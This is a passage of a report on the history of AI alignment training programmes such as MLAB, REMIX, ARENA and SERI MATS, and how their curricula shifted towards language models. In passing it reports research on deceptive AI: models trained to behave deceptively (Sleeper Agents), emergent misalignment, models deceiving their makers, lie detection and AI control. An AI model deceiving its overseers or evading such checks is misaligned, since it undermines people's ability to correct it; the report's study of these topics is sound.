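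The participant also tried feature visualisation, which AGISF covered in a reading. They started with an image of random pixels and repeatedly adjusted it to raise a classifier's score for one category. After 1,000 steps the image was still mostly noise. Building the image out of smooth waves instead of separate pixels worked better, but after 2,000 steps the chain it was supposed to show was still hard to recognise. The pictures in the AGISF article are much clearer, so someone who only read the article might not have realised how hard they are to produce.

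### Engineering or alignment?

The outline of the first three weeks has 15 items, not counting the optional days. Six are mainly about language models: building BERT, building GPT-2, training both further, interpretability on GPT-2, reinforcement learning on language models, and further work on transformer interpretability. Only the two on interpretability clearly belong to alignment research. Reinforcement learning on language models is a borderline case, because both RLHF and a lot of ordinary product development depend on it.

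The outline is therefore evidence that MLAB taught language-model engineering. It is much weaker evidence that MLAB taught people to align language models, because it doesn't include most of the methods AGISF covered, such as debate and iterated amplification.

In the survey at the end of the first run, some participants were surprised that the main curriculum didn't have more on alignment. Shlegeris replied that alignment research on machine-learning systems needs basically the same skills as understanding those systems in general, so people might as well study the systems first and apply what they learned to alignment later. Interpretability was a partial exception, because Shlegeris considered it a good way to learn how the systems work and useful for several kinds of research.

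This is a reasonable argument about skills, but participants still had to learn elsewhere which problems to apply them to. Many probably had already done so, since Redwood Research strongly favoured applicants who wanted to work on alignment or other parts of effective altruism, and such people were likely to know the classical arguments.

No listed session covered decision theory, embedded agency or the classical arguments. The closest to alignment theory was the optional day on eliciting latent knowledge, but that problem concerns trained networks, so it doesn't count as agent foundations. Participants could still have heard about agent foundations informally, since the bootcamp took place at Constellation, a shared office where some MIRI staff also worked. The bootcamp also included daily readings and several question sessions with researchers, but the outline doesn't list the readings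 or name the researchers.

Redwood also recommended the bootcamp to people planning to do theoretical alignment research, reasoning that they would benefit from knowing machine-learning techniques. Wentworth and Ngo had similar expectations of people going into agent foundations. Attending MLAB is therefore only weak evidence that someone had decided on prosaic alignment, although the course gave future theorists no practice at theory.

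### The second run

Redwood planned the second MLAB for 15 August to 2 September 2022, with about 40 places. It overlapped with only the last week of ML Safety Scholars, and students could skip that week, so an undergraduate could do both programs.

The organisers expected to teach transformer interpretability more systematically this time because Redwood's staff had spent much of the period since the first run researching it and had, in their words, "a bunch more opinions now". They also considered adding more mathematics. The increase in interpretability didn't displace any theory, since the first run had almost none.

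The planned contents may have changed again before August, as they had before January. When Redwood Research asked participants in the second run how likely they were to recommend future bootcamps, their answers averaged 9.2 out of 10. Redwood later said it had no plans for a third run.

### REMIX

That winter Redwood ran an interpretability programme, announced in *Apply to the Redwood Research Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment (REMIX)* (Nadeau, Xander123 and colleagues, 2022). Redwood expected to accept 30 to 50 people for at least a month each, and offered to pay them. Most of the time was for original research in small groups, probably on GPT-2-small. The first week was for training, with pair programming as at MLAB.

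| Day | Planned exercise |
|---|---|
| Monday | Use Redwood's software to intervene in a network and record the effects |
| Tuesday | Reproduce results about induction heads in a small language model |
| Wednesday | Investigate the same induction heads with causal scrubbing |
| Thursday | Reproduce causal-scrubbing results on a model that checks whether brackets balance |
| Friday | Reproduce results about indirect object identification |

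Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that move information from one place in a text to another. Induction heads are attention heads that continue repeated patterns. If "Mrs Dalloway" has already appeared in a text, they make "Dalloway" more likely after the next "Mrs".

Indirect object identification is the ability to complete a sentence such as "Bob and Alice went to the store and Alice gave an apple to" with "Bob". Redwood's researchers had worked out which attention heads in GPT-2-small were involved and what each one did. But when they removed the influence of the heads that seemed mainly responsible, the model still did the task surprisingly well. Other heads had changed their behaviour to compensate, and the researchers didn't know why. So an explanation could look convincing and still leave out part of the mechanism.

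Causal scrubbing was Redwood's method for testing such explanations. A researcher first states what information each part of the network uses. The method then replaces each part's activity with its activity on another input, chosen so that the swap shouldn't matter if the explanation is right. For example, the researcher might propose that one part of the bracket-checking model registers only whether a sequence has as many opening brackets as closing ones. This is true of both "(())" and "()()", so the researcher can run the model on one sequence and insert that part's activity from the other. If the model then does much worse, the explanation is wrong or incomplete. If it does equally well, the explanation has survived one test, but Nadeau and colleagues stressed that the method can't confirm explanations, only reject them.

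They hoped interpretability would eventually distinguish between two systems that behave identically in training, one of which behaves well only to deceive its makers. REMIX participants were therefore practising alignment research on language models, which was only a small part of MLAB. The first week's schedule again had nothing on decision theory, embedded agency or the classical arguments.

Shlegeris had doubts about how useful the research would be. Redwood had picked behaviours that it expected to be easy to explain, which Shlegeris called "streetlight interpretability", after the mistake of searching only where the light is good. When the researchers studied what makes a model output "is" rather than "was", they found a huge number of small effects instead of a neat mechanism. Shlegeris suspected that most language model behaviour is more like this. Redwood therefore decided to run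 REMIX partly to train people and gain experience with large projects, as well as for the value of the results.

### Comparing hours

MLAB participants programmed for about eight hours a day, five days a week, or six if they worked the optional day. Over three weeks, this came to 120 to 144 hours, not counting lectures and readings. That is 11 to 13 times as long as the core readings in the late-2022 AGISF syllabus, which took about 11 hours, and about four or five times as long as AGISF's readings, discussions and minimum project time combined.

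This can completely change the apparent balance of a person's training. The table shows the figures for someone who did AGISF's core readings and all 120 hours of the first MLAB, on the rough assumption that each of the bootcamp's 15 items took eight hours.

| What to count | Total hours | Share on language models | Share on agent foundations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGISF core readings only | 10.75 | 7% | About 4% |
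| Readings plus MLAB's interpretability | 34.75 | 48% | About 1% |
| Readings plus all of MLAB | 130.75 | 37% | Under 0.4% |

Language models have a higher share in the second row than in the third because the third row includes many hours on image classifiers, optimisation and splitting work among processors. The assumption of equal time could easily be wrong. If language models took up 30% of the bootcamp instead of 40%, their share in the third row would fall to 28%.

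The percentages also don't measure how much a person learned about either subject, because an hour spent hunting for a bug isn't equivalent to an hour spent reading about embedded agency. They do suggest that including or excluding bootcamps affects the balance far more than how any single paper is classified.

If Redwood filled all 40 places in August, 68 people attended the two runs and did at least 8,160 hours of programming in total. About 760 people would have had to finish AGISF's core readings to spend as many hours. A count weighted by people would therefore look much more like AGISF than a count weighted by hours would.

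### ARENA and other descendants

Others soon copied MLAB. *ML Summer Bootcamp Reflection* describes a version that an effective altruism group at Aalto University in Finland ran from 16 to 26 August 2022. Its organiser had wanted to attend MLAB but had visa problems.

Cambridge, Berkeley and Boston all had bootcamps in early 2023. Cambridge received 125 applications for 20 places and held another bootcamp that spring. *Apply to the Cambridge ML for Alignment Bootcamp (CaMLAB)* (hannah, 2023) gives a daily plan for the spring bootcamp, which condensed MLAB's material into ten weekdays. The first five days covered rendering images, convolutions (the operation with which image classifiers scan for patterns), ResNet, backpropagation, and training. The next three were on transformers, with one day for building a GPT model and two for interpretability. The last two were on reinforcement learning.

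According to ML for Good's *ML4G 2.0*, MLAB and a later bootcamp, ARENA, focused mainly on engineering. ML for Good drew on their exercises but added many more workshops on strategy, governance and conceptual AI safety.

ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, combined MLAB's material with Hilton's curriculum. Its second run lasted six weeks in May and June 2023, and the organisers aimed for at least 240 hours. That is about 22 times the core reading for AGISF's governance option in early 2023, which totals 650 minutes by the times in *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)*. The four taught chapters covered the basics (five days), transformers and interpretability (eight), reinforcement learning (seven) and training at scale (four), and participants then did their own projects. One project studied how a maze-solving network came to pursue the wrong goal, so not all the alignment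 research was about language models.

The organisers conceded in *ARENA 2.0* that interpretability had taken up a very large share of the time spent on alignment. They defended it as a subject that newcomers could research without much prior knowledge or computing power. But they also thought it was popular with new researchers partly because courses like theirs had produced so much teaching material on it. They planned to add work on adversarial training and scalable oversight, and to assign readings on iterated amplification while participants implemented RLHF. They did not include agent foundations among the subjects they hoped to add.

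People who never attended ARENA also used its exercises. Neel Nanda's group in SERI MATS, a mentorship programme, used them during its training phase, and six of the 15 participants rated them among the three most helpful resources.

By 2025, ARENA was running five-week courses in London, and it reported 27 participants for that September and October. The next run, in January and February 2026, had 29. The course began with an optional week on the basics, followed by a week each on transformers and interpretability, reinforcement learning, and evaluations of language models, then a week of projects. In the evaluations week, participants wrote tests for dangerous abilities and built agents out of language models. The interpretability week still included induction heads and indirect object identification, which REMIX participants had studied three years earlier. Two of the four taught weeks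 were now entirely about language models, and the reinforcement learning week was partly about them.

After that run, ARENA's founder, Callum McDougall, wrote a chapter on "alignment science" with five sets of exercises. One set covers emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in many other situations. Another covers investigator agents, AI systems that examine other models for problems.

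The expanded curriculum was ready for ARENA's May–June 2026 run. ARENA received 571 applications, and 26 people finished. The curriculum also had new material on AI control, which means limiting the harm a model could do even if it were trying to cause harm. The weekly headings stayed the same, and each of McDougall's five sets takes one or two days, so participants probably couldn't do them all. But ARENA was now teaching language model alignment directly, whereas MLAB had mostly left people to apply their engineering to it later. None of the weekly topics or new exercise sets was on agent foundations.

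Other organisers continued to reuse the material. The Applied Cognitive Oversight Tracker lists CAMBRIA, a three-week bootcamp in New York in July 2026, whose organisers planned to teach interpretability and reinforcement learning from ARENA's curriculum.

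## What did mentorship programmes have people work on?

Mentorship programmes placed newcomers with established researchers, who usually decided what the newcomers worked on, whereas the bootcamps set everyone the same exercises. The subjects in a mentorship programme therefore depended on which mentors the organisers recruited, and one mentor willing to supervise agent foundations was enough for a programme to include it.

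The best-documented programme is SERI MATS, the ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program, which the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) started in late 2021. Agent foundations had a larger share there than in courses. About a quarter of the mentors in the winter 2022 cohort worked on it, whereas it made up 6% of AGISF's core readings at the time. By "theory", the organisers meant reasoning about alignment from first principles instead of running experiments, which covers much more than agent foundations. One of their examples was *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which is about trained networks, so someone could spend months on theory at SERI MATS without working on decision theory or logic.

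### A first cohort with one mentor

Evan Hubinger mentored the whole first cohort. The organisers asked AGISF's discussion leaders to suggest promising participants, interviewed them, and paid the ones they chose to do a six-week trial at 10 hours a week. That is about twice the time a typical AGISF participant spent on readings, discussions and a minimum-length project. The scholars worked through Hubinger's reading list, then each explained and extended an existing piece of research, usually an Alignment Forum post. Hubinger used the results to decide who could go on to spend two months on a problem from his list.

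LessWrong's *MATS Program*, a list of posts connected with the programme, includes several from that December. One applied neuroscience to alignment. Another dealt with systems that change the data they will later receive, as a video recommender does when it changes what its users like to watch. Callum McDougall, who later founded ARENA, a bootcamp with no agent foundations, wrote about Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis. This idea from the theory of agents is that very different minds will settle on many of the same concepts, such as "tree", because those concepts summarise the details that matter from a distance.

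### Summer 2022

*SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022* (Kidd, Warlop and Oliver Z, 2022) lists six mentors for the second cohort: Alex Gray, Beth Barnes, Hubinger, John Wentworth, Leo Gao and Stuart Armstrong. The organisers thought the field had no settled approach, so they wanted to support many agendas that were unlikely to fail for the same reason. Because they considered mentors' time the scarcest resource, each mentor set selection questions for applicants, and the organisers preferred to reject a strong applicant rather than admit a weak one.

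The plan was four weeks of reading and discussion at about 10 hours a week, a two-week trial project with a mentor, and then eight weeks of research in Berkeley. For the first few months, the organisers generally preferred scholars to help with a mentor's agenda rather than develop their own.

Three of the six count here as language-model mentors. Barnes worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Gray at OpenAI, and Gao had helped build openly available language models at EleutherAI, a research collective. Wentworth counts under agent foundations. Hubinger counts under general deep learning because his questions were about trained networks, though he mostly addressed them by argument.

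Armstrong is harder to classify. At Aligned AI, a company he had co-founded, he was working on how a system should extend its goals to new situations. This problem arises for trained networks, but it is also part of value learning, one of the six topics in MIRI's old research guide. So one of the six mentors worked on agent foundations, or two if Armstrong is counted.

These figures count mentors, and scholars weren't divided evenly among them. MATS's *Summer 2022* lists 31 fellows and seven mentors, one more mentor than the announcement. An equal division would have given Wentworth four or five fellows. But in *MATS Models*, Wentworth (2022) described putting participants into teams of three and having about 15 people do one of the exercises together. If all 15 were in his stream and stayed for the whole programme, he had nearly half the cohort, but some may have come from other streams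 or left after the training.

Each team in the stream had a theorist, an experimentalist and a "distillitator", who drew out the other two's ideas in conversation and wrote up the work. Wentworth justified this mix by the amount of information needed to find a correct theory. Picking one theory out of a million takes about 20 yes-or-no answers, since 2²⁰ is just over a million, and there are far more than a million possible theories. Experiments can supply the answers, but someone first has to work out which questions would rule out a large share of them. Few people are good at both jobs, so Wentworth paired specialists.

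Other scholars that summer wrote theory about language models, so their posts don't fit a division between theorists and people who study language models. Johannes Treutlein, who worked under Hubinger, wrote a post about which goals developers should train large language models to have. A scholar called tamera proposed overseeing language models by having them reason in text that people could check.

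Thomas Larsen's case also shows that joining a theorist's stream didn't always lead to more work on agent foundations. Larsen worked with Wentworth that summer and with Nate Soares the following winter. In a testimonial for MATS, he recalled that without the programme he would have been studying infra-Bayesianism independently, because he liked mathematics and had no view of his own about which parts of alignment mattered.

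### Seventeen mentors in winter 2022

*SERI MATS Program* (Kidd, Warlop and Smith, 2022) listed 17 mentors for the next cohort, nearly three times as many as had been announced for the previous one. The new cohort had a separate stream for each research agenda. The table classifies the mentors by their main work at the time.

| Category | Mentors | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | Andrew Critch, Vanessa Kosoy, Nate Soares, John Wentworth | 4 |
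| Language-model | Beth Barnes, Owain Evans, Neel Nanda | 3 |
| General deep-learning | Stuart Armstrong, Rebecca Gorman, Vivek Hebbar, Dan Hendrycks, Evan Hubinger, Victoria Krakovna, Richard Ngo, Quintin Pope, Alex Turner | 9 |
| Governance and other | Jesse Clifton | 1 |

The four people in the first row are fairly clear cases. Soares wrote MIRI's research guide, Kosoy developed infra-Bayesianism, and Critch was writing about how to define the boundary between an agent and its surroundings. In the second row, Nanda studied how transformers work internally, Evans tested whether language models answer truthfully, and Barnes was working on ways to test them for dangerous abilities.

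Three people in the third row could be counted under agent foundations instead. Gorman worked with Armstrong at Aligned AI, so any doubt about how to classify one applies to both. Clifton's agenda on conflict between AI systems is a borderline case, as it was in the AGISF counts. Moving all three would raise agent foundations from 24% of the mentors to 41%.

Turner and Pope were developing shard theory, an account of how rewards during training shape a system's values. The work began as theory, but Turner's scholars spent much of that winter on experiments with trained networks. Hubinger has done both theoretical and experimental work. MATS later described *Risks from Learned Optimization* as very theoretical and *Sleeper Agents*, in which he and others trained language models to behave deceptively, as very empirical. If everyone who worked largely by argument counted as a theorist, including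 Hubinger, Turner, Pope, Hebbar and Ngo, 12 of the 17 would be theorists. That count fits what the organisers meant by theory, but it would be a poor estimate of how many mentors worked on agent foundations.

MATS's *Winter 2023* reports a cohort of 58 fellows, an average of 3.4 per mentor. At that average, the four agent foundations mentors would have had about 14 fellows between them. But their share of the cohort would have been 7% if they took one fellow each, and 41% if they took six each. Stream sizes can vary at least this much, since one interpretability mentor took 10 fellows a year later.

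MATS also gave new scholars shared preparation before they started their research. In several cohorts this was Ngo's course Alignment 201, which had an optional track on agent foundations. The winter announcement asked for applicants who knew the field as well as someone who had finished AGISF. Some prepared for much longer. In *Reflections on my 5 month AI alignment upskilling grant*, Jay described studying for five months on a grant before joining Evans's stream, and gave AGISF's discussions much of the credit for forming independent views about alignment.

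### Six weeks with Wentworth

*Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth* (RohanS, 2022) is a scholar's account of training in a theory stream in winter 2022. The scholar attended online workshops four days a week for six weeks. The workshops usually lasted about an hour, with homework between some of them.

| Week | Subject | Some of the exercises |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Introduction | Find a disagreement about alignment with each new partner; list alignment proposals and try to break them; predict where a ball will land after rolling off a ramp |
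| 2 | Experiments | Train a small image classifier and analyse its weights; look for ways in which published experiments fail to measure what they claim to |
| 3 | Writing | Learn a piece of mathematics slightly too hard for you, then explain it |
| 4 | Theory | Turn an intuitive idea into a definition; state a conjecture and try to prove it |
| 5 | Strategy | Look for everyday evidence about alignment proposals; imagine a new measuring instrument for the field |
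| 6 | Plans | Answer questions about the most important problems; present a plan and get Wentworth's comments |

In one exercise, participants imagined a computer that could run any program instantly and tried to write a program for it that solved a piece of the alignment problem. For example, the program might take a neural network and report whether it contained a mesa-optimizer and, if so, what goal the mesa-optimizer was pursuing. Because computing power was unlimited, anything that still stopped the programmer was a gap in understanding. Shannon's chess program, which could not be run in practice, had served a similar purpose. RohanS couldn't think how to begin, so never reached the obstacles that the exercise was supposed to reveal.

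The experiment in week 2 concerned the weights of a network that recognises handwritten digits. Training adjusts the weights until the network's error is near the bottom of a valley. Near the bottom, moving the weights a distance d in one of the valley's main directions raises the error by roughly

½λd²,

where λ is the curvature in that direction. If λ is 100, a step of 0.1 raises the error by 0.5. If λ is 0.01, the same step raises it by 0.00005, so the weights can change a good deal in that direction with almost no effect on what the network does.

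Participants had to compute these curvatures for their own network and work out what they were measuring. The background reading was by Hebbar, a mentor that winter who had written about which networks end up in broad, flat valleys. A broad valley contains more settings of the weights, so training is more likely to end in one. RohanS and some others found this week very difficult and didn't get far.

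The theory week dealt more directly with agents. Participants read Critch's essay on boundaries, then had about 10 minutes in small groups to define a boundary mathematically with as few assumptions as possible. They picked one group's definition, looked for mistakes in it, and found that they also needed a definition of power or control. They then considered whether an AI system that respected such boundaries would be safe. Nobody thought they had found the right definition, but RohanS called the exercise useful and fun.

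Later in the week, participants tried to turn an intuitive claim into a mathematical statement and prove it. Wentworth had used a party as his example in the summer. The host wants ten people in one room on a night when they could be doing almost anything. The invitations have to agree, because the plan fails if half of them give a different time. The general claim is that a system which steers the world into a small set of outcomes must choose actions that consistently work in the same direction. The task is then to define "steers" and "same direction" precisely. A partner helps by demanding concrete examples, and Wentworth found that practically nobody did this persistently enough.

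This workshop went badly in the winter. Wentworth commented under RohanS's post that many participants had defined a concept but never claimed anything about it. He thought he should have stressed that a conjecture needs some properties to assume and others to derive.

Only three of the 24 sessions, all in the theory week, clearly dealt with formal questions about agents. Most of the others were practice in general research skills, and several used existing alignment proposals as material. In week 5, for instance, Wentworth compared debate between AI systems to jury trials and saw juries' mistakes as a bad sign for debate. RohanS was inclined to agree but wanted to hear the best case for debate first. RohanS chose to study transformers for the writing exercise. The technical background came from elsewhere, mainly Wentworth's long study guide. Wentworth thought it would take about a year to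 produce researchers with skills like his own, and the summer's training had lasted three weeks.

By the end, RohanS had concluded that they preferred theory and writing to experiments, and still didn't know how to divide their time between learning and research.

### A month with Nanda

The training for Nanda's interpretability stream a year later was very different. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues (2024), who ran MATS, described it in their review of the winter 2023–24 programme. Nanda accepted 30 people for a remote course from 20 November to 22 December. Participants watched him do research live, heard lectures on the main techniques, and did research challenges together, with a lot of pair programming. Reading groups covered four papers on how transformers work internally, including the one on indirect object identification that Redwood had used in REMIX.

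Participants spent the last two weeks on a research project in pairs. Nanda chose 10 of the 30 to continue in Berkeley, mainly based on these projects, and pairs who got through continued the same work. The course was popular enough that some people took it with no chance of going on to Berkeley.

Participants in Nanda's stream were learning the methods of one subfield well enough to produce a result within weeks. Wentworth's participants practised finding a problem and making it precise, so they had less to show after six weeks. Nanda's course wasn't purely technical, since it included a discussion of whether interpretability was useful at all. Comparing streams from the same winter would be fairer, as MATS had changed in other ways by 2023, but the difference in method is much larger than one would expect from a year's growth in the programme.

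### What the scholars produced

Much of the scholars' early work on agent foundations explained or examined their mentors' ideas. Magdalena Wache wrote an illustrated introduction to Garrabrant's finite factored sets. David Matolcsi posted a long, mostly critical review of infra-Bayesianism in February 2023, with a companion piece comparing it to classical learning theory. In March, another group published the main claims and theorems of the natural abstraction agenda, along with objections to them.

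A paper by Caspar Oesterheld, Treutlein and others reached new mathematical results. It concerns experts whose predictions affect what they predict. Suppose people hear a forecast about a bank run, and the chance of a run is 40% plus 0.4 times whatever probability the expert announces. If the expert announces 67%, the chance is 67%, so the forecast is accurate. Suppose also that the expert pays a penalty equal to the square of the gap between the forecast and what happens, counting a run as 1 and no run as 0. This rule normally rewards honesty. The average penalty for announcing 67% is

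0.67 × 0.33² + 0.33 × 0.67² ≈ 0.22.

If the expert announces 100%, the chance of a run rises to only 80%, so the forecast is wrong. But the penalty is now 1 in 20% of cases and 0 in the rest, which averages 0.20. The expert does better by exaggerating, because the exaggeration makes the outcome easier to predict.

Oesterheld and colleagues showed that, for events with two outcomes, other scoring rules can bring the best forecast as close as one likes to an accurate one, provided the forecast's influence is limited. This is impossible for more than two outcomes. The paper is close to agent foundations because it concerns how an agent should reason about a world that its own predictions change. Yet MATS's *Johannes Treutlein* places him in Hubinger's stream, which the table above lists under general deep learning.

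In empirical work, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins found strings of text that made GPT models behave strangely. When asked to repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp", a model might fail, evade the request or insult the user. This probably happened because the string had its own entry in the model's vocabulary but hardly ever appeared in its training data, so the model had learned almost nothing about it.

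Turner and several scholars developed a way to steer language models without training them. They ran a model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and recorded its internal activity h at one layer. While the model wrote a new text, they added a multiple c of the difference:

h + c(h_Love − h_Hate).

This pushed the text towards positive sentiment and had little effect on the model's other abilities. David Udell, one of the scholars, had been posting notes on textbooks from MIRI's and Wentworth's study guides. He wrote an overview of shard theory in August 2022 and then joined this work on language models, so studying theory first didn't commit him to agent foundations.

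In Evans's area, Lorenzo Pacchiardi and colleagues built a lie detector for language models. It follows a suspicious answer with a fixed set of unrelated yes-or-no questions, then classifies the replies with a simple statistical model. The researchers fitted it to examples of GPT-3.5 lying about facts, and it also worked on other models and other kinds of lies.

MATS displays eight papers on its page for the winter cohort. Six are mainly about language models, one is about a maze-solving network, and one is the paper on predictions. These papers are better evidence of which work led to conference publications than of how scholars spent the winter, because theorists were more likely to publish their work as forum posts. The page also includes papers from well after the programme ended, at least one of them by a scholar who joined in summer 2023.

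### AI Safety Camp, PIBBSS and Refine

Other programmes gave newcomers more say over their subjects. AI Safety Camp brought together small teams for projects that lasted weeks or months. In 2020, one team tested whether rewards that a system had learned in some environments would carry over to new ones. In 2021, another started the coin experiments on goal misgeneralisation that Ngo later assigned in AGISF. By 2022, one team was working with Wentworth on why evolution and training might produce systems made of separate parts, while another studied how language models could help alignment researchers. The camp supported both theory and language model projects, but these examples are too few to show what share each made up.

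Two programmes in 2022 aimed to bring in ideas that existing agendas might be missing. PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) paired about 20 researchers from the natural and social sciences with alignment mentors for a summer. Someone who studied evolution or institutions could ask what their field implied about AI systems.

Refine was smaller, with five participants in its first cohort. Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, ran it to help people develop their own research agendas instead of joining someone else's. Conjecture also supported more conventional mentorship. In October 2022, Open Philanthropy recommended a $457,380 grant for Conjecture to host a London extension of MATS.

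Both programmes involved a lot of theory, as the SERI MATS organisers used the term. Neither was mainly a course in agent foundations, although some participants worked on closely related questions. Counting the programmes as agent foundations would greatly overstate how many newcomers were learning decision theory or logic, but leaving them out would make the field look more focused on machine-learning experiments than it was.

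### MATS after 2022

By its fifth cohort, in winter 2023–24, MATS had become mainly a programme for experiments on trained networks. Interpretability featured in 52% of the scholars' final presentations. Rocket and colleagues concluded that this was too much and planned to reduce its share in later cohorts. More generally, they worried about steering the field by accident, since they were training about 60 people when they estimated there were roughly 500 technical researchers.

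They named 23 mentors for that cohort, although their summary gives 20. Only Kosoy clearly belongs under agent foundations, and she advertised her stream under that name. Critch, Soares and Wentworth weren't on the list. Clifton, Oesterheld and David Dalrymple, who was working on ways to prove AI systems safe, are borderline cases. Agent foundations therefore had between 4% and 17% of the mentors, compared with 24% to 41% a year earlier.

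MATS had also replaced Alignment 201 with seven weekly strategy discussions, on subjects such as how advanced AI will arise and what governments could do about it. None was specifically about agent foundations. The median scholar attended four, and just over half of scholars would have preferred fewer discussions.

The next cohort, in summer 2024, covered a broader mix of subjects. In *AI Safety Fieldbuilding*, Kidd grouped the mentors by subject and listed eight under evaluations, including Hubinger and Evans. Other groups covered governance, cooperation between AI systems, and provably safe AI. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the mathematicians behind logical induction, appears under "value alignment", so a count of agent foundations mentors based on these headings would miss him.

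More recent posts are hard to generalise from. The newest posts on the first page of AI Alignment Forum's *MATS Program* in November 2025 are about training language models. One found that training a model on its final answers can make its written reasoning less revealing. But Turner, who had once posted as TurnTrout about working through mathematics textbooks, co-wrote all the 2025 posts on the page, so they are evidence about only one stream.

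MATS has since grown a great deal. Its *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* now puts each cohort at about 120 fellows and 100 mentors. The programme's name changed from ML Alignment Theory Scholars to ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, and MATS now stands for Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security.

MATS's *Summer 2026* still lists agent foundations as a stream subject, along with interpretability, control, evaluations, governance and cybersecurity. The current tracks are empirical research, theory, strategy and forecasting, policy and governance, systems security, biosecurity, and founding new organisations. The theory track covers research on the mathematical and philosophical principles of agency, alignment and safe reasoning, which is close to this report's definition of agent foundations.

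The tracks differ in size, so one track in seven may not hold a seventh of the fellows. Because the programme grew, agent foundations could also lose share without losing people. In a cohort of 120, about 12% of the places would match the roughly 14 scholars it would have had in winter 2022 if places had been divided evenly.

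## Why did the balance move?

The balance changed in two ways. AGISF added readings on language models and gave agent foundations somewhat less space. New programmes such as MLAB and ML Safety Scholars taught people to train networks and scheduled no agent foundations. The second change was much larger in hours, and the two may have different causes.

Organisers gave reasons for many individual decisions but said little about the overall trend. The table lists six possible causes, the evidence one would expect if each had mattered, and whether anyone cited it.

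| Possible cause | Expected effect | Direct testimony |
|---|---|---|
| New results on language models | New readings soon after each result | Redwood gave its own research as a reason to teach more interpretability; for AGISF there is only timing |
| Less from MIRI | Loss of agent foundations after 2020 | None from course organisers |
| Who wrote the syllabus | Courses that resemble their authors' own work | Hilton said his selection reflected his tastes |
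| Learners' wishes | Fewer abstract readings after complaints | Some learners asked for this, but no organiser credited them with the overall change |
| Ease of teaching | Growth in subjects with exercises that are easy to check | Shlegeris recommended small coding exercises; an AGISF organiser recalled a lack of suitable readings |
| Jobs, money and shorter timelines | Growth in skills that employers wanted soon | Mukobi cited jobs; only people outside the courses cited timelines |

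### New results

OpenAI published GPT-3 in mid-2020, but the AGISF syllabus of early 2021 had no reading mainly about a language model, so an impressive model evidently wasn't enough to change the course. Language models entered the core readings later, through papers that used them to study an alignment problem or to look inside a network.

| Core reading | Published | First surviving AGISF syllabus with it in the core |
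|---|---|---|
| Learning to summarise | September 2020 | October 2021 |
| Summarising books | September 2021 | October 2021 |
| InstructGPT | January 2022 | Late 2022 |
| Red-teaming | February 2022 | Late 2022 |
| Editing facts in GPT | February 2022 | Late 2022 |
| AI-written critiques | June 2022 | Late 2022 |

Ngo added the work on summarising books within about a month of its publication. He left the earlier work on summaries out of the pilot, although it was four months old when the pilot began. New papers were therefore necessary for the change but not sufficient. The dates also can't explain why Ngo preferred these papers to others from the same year.

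Transformer interpretability had less effect on AGISF than one might expect. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, by Elhage and colleagues, came out in December 2021, but a year later Ngo still listed it as a further reading. Its length may have kept it out of the core readings, since it was listed at 90 minutes and all the core readings on interpretability together took 95. The effect on bootcamps was clearer, because Redwood's staff had spent months on this research and wanted to teach what they had learned.

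GPT-3 also gave participants something to experiment with, which the reading counts don't measure. In one exercise, Ngo had them ask an OpenAI model how it would achieve some large-scale goal, then how it would carry out each step, and so on until the answers stopped making sense. He also suggested a project on cases where a model could do what a user wanted but didn't. For example, if a user's program already contained a subtle bug, Codex might match the user's style by adding more bugs. Someone could try this in an afternoon without knowing how to train a network.

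### MIRI's change of plan

In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Nate Soares wrote that a project begun in 2017 had "largely failed", because neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. The project was separate from agent foundations. In it, they had looked for a practical way to build alignable AI without relying on gradient descent. Soares thought the work was going too slowly, given how soon AGI might arrive, but he didn't know whether the fault lay in the execution, the theory or the difficulty of the problem. Some of the staff left, some tried to rescue the research, and others moved on to new experiments.

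In an online discussion of the update, a MIRI employee confirmed that the organisation was still working on agent foundations. It had published a good deal that year. Garrabrant and Demski greatly expanded *Embedded Agency*, Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, and Garrabrant introduced Cartesian frames. The usual model takes the boundary between an agent and its surroundings as given. In a Cartesian frame, the boundary depends on how one chooses to divide up the situation, so the same system can count as one agent or several.

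The timing also fits poorly with the idea that MIRI's priorities determined what others taught. MIRI had moved its main effort away from agent foundations in 2017, so courses should have started dropping the subject soon afterwards. Instead, RAISE was building its prerequisites around agent foundations in 2018, and Ngo kept *Embedded Agency* in the core through 2022. MIRI's researchers were also still teaching then, since Soares mentored at SERI MATS that winter.

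MIRI's secrecy may have mattered more than its change of plan. It kept most of its research private by default and warned that the public part was unrepresentative. Course organisers couldn't assign the private work or tell newcomers much about what the best-known organisation in agent foundations was doing.

The pandemic seems to have reduced the number of MIRI's events. The last AIRCS workshops took place in early 2020, and in March MIRI moved most of its operations from Berkeley to more rural areas. By December its staff were considering leaving Berkeley for good. But AIRCS had mainly taught rationality and the case for AI risk, so newcomers lost little training in decision theory when the workshops stopped.

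### Who wrote the syllabuses?

Most guides resemble their authors' research. Soares sent students to mathematical logic, Wentworth to economics and biology, Hendrycks to robustness, and Redwood's staff to transformers. This explains the differences between programmes better than the other explanations do. It could also have shifted the balance over time without anyone changing their mind, because MIRI had barely revised its guide since 2015, while the new programmes of 2022 came mostly from people who worked on trained networks.

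AGISF is a harder case because Ngo compiled every version up to 2022. However, he left his PhD in 2021 to work at OpenAI, according to Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours. The early 2021 syllabus had no language-model readings, while the October one had two, both on OpenAI's research. In late 2022, three of the five language-model readings described OpenAI's work.

Ngo's new job at OpenAI could explain the shift, though no one has said that OpenAI influenced the syllabus. The state of the literature could also explain it. OpenAI had published much of the best-known research on training language models with human feedback, so a syllabus author at a university might well have made the same choices. The changes also don't match Ngo's work at the time. He was working on governance and forecasting when Filan interviewed him in March 2022, yet his next revisions cut more time from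 governance than from agent foundations.

### What did learners ask for?

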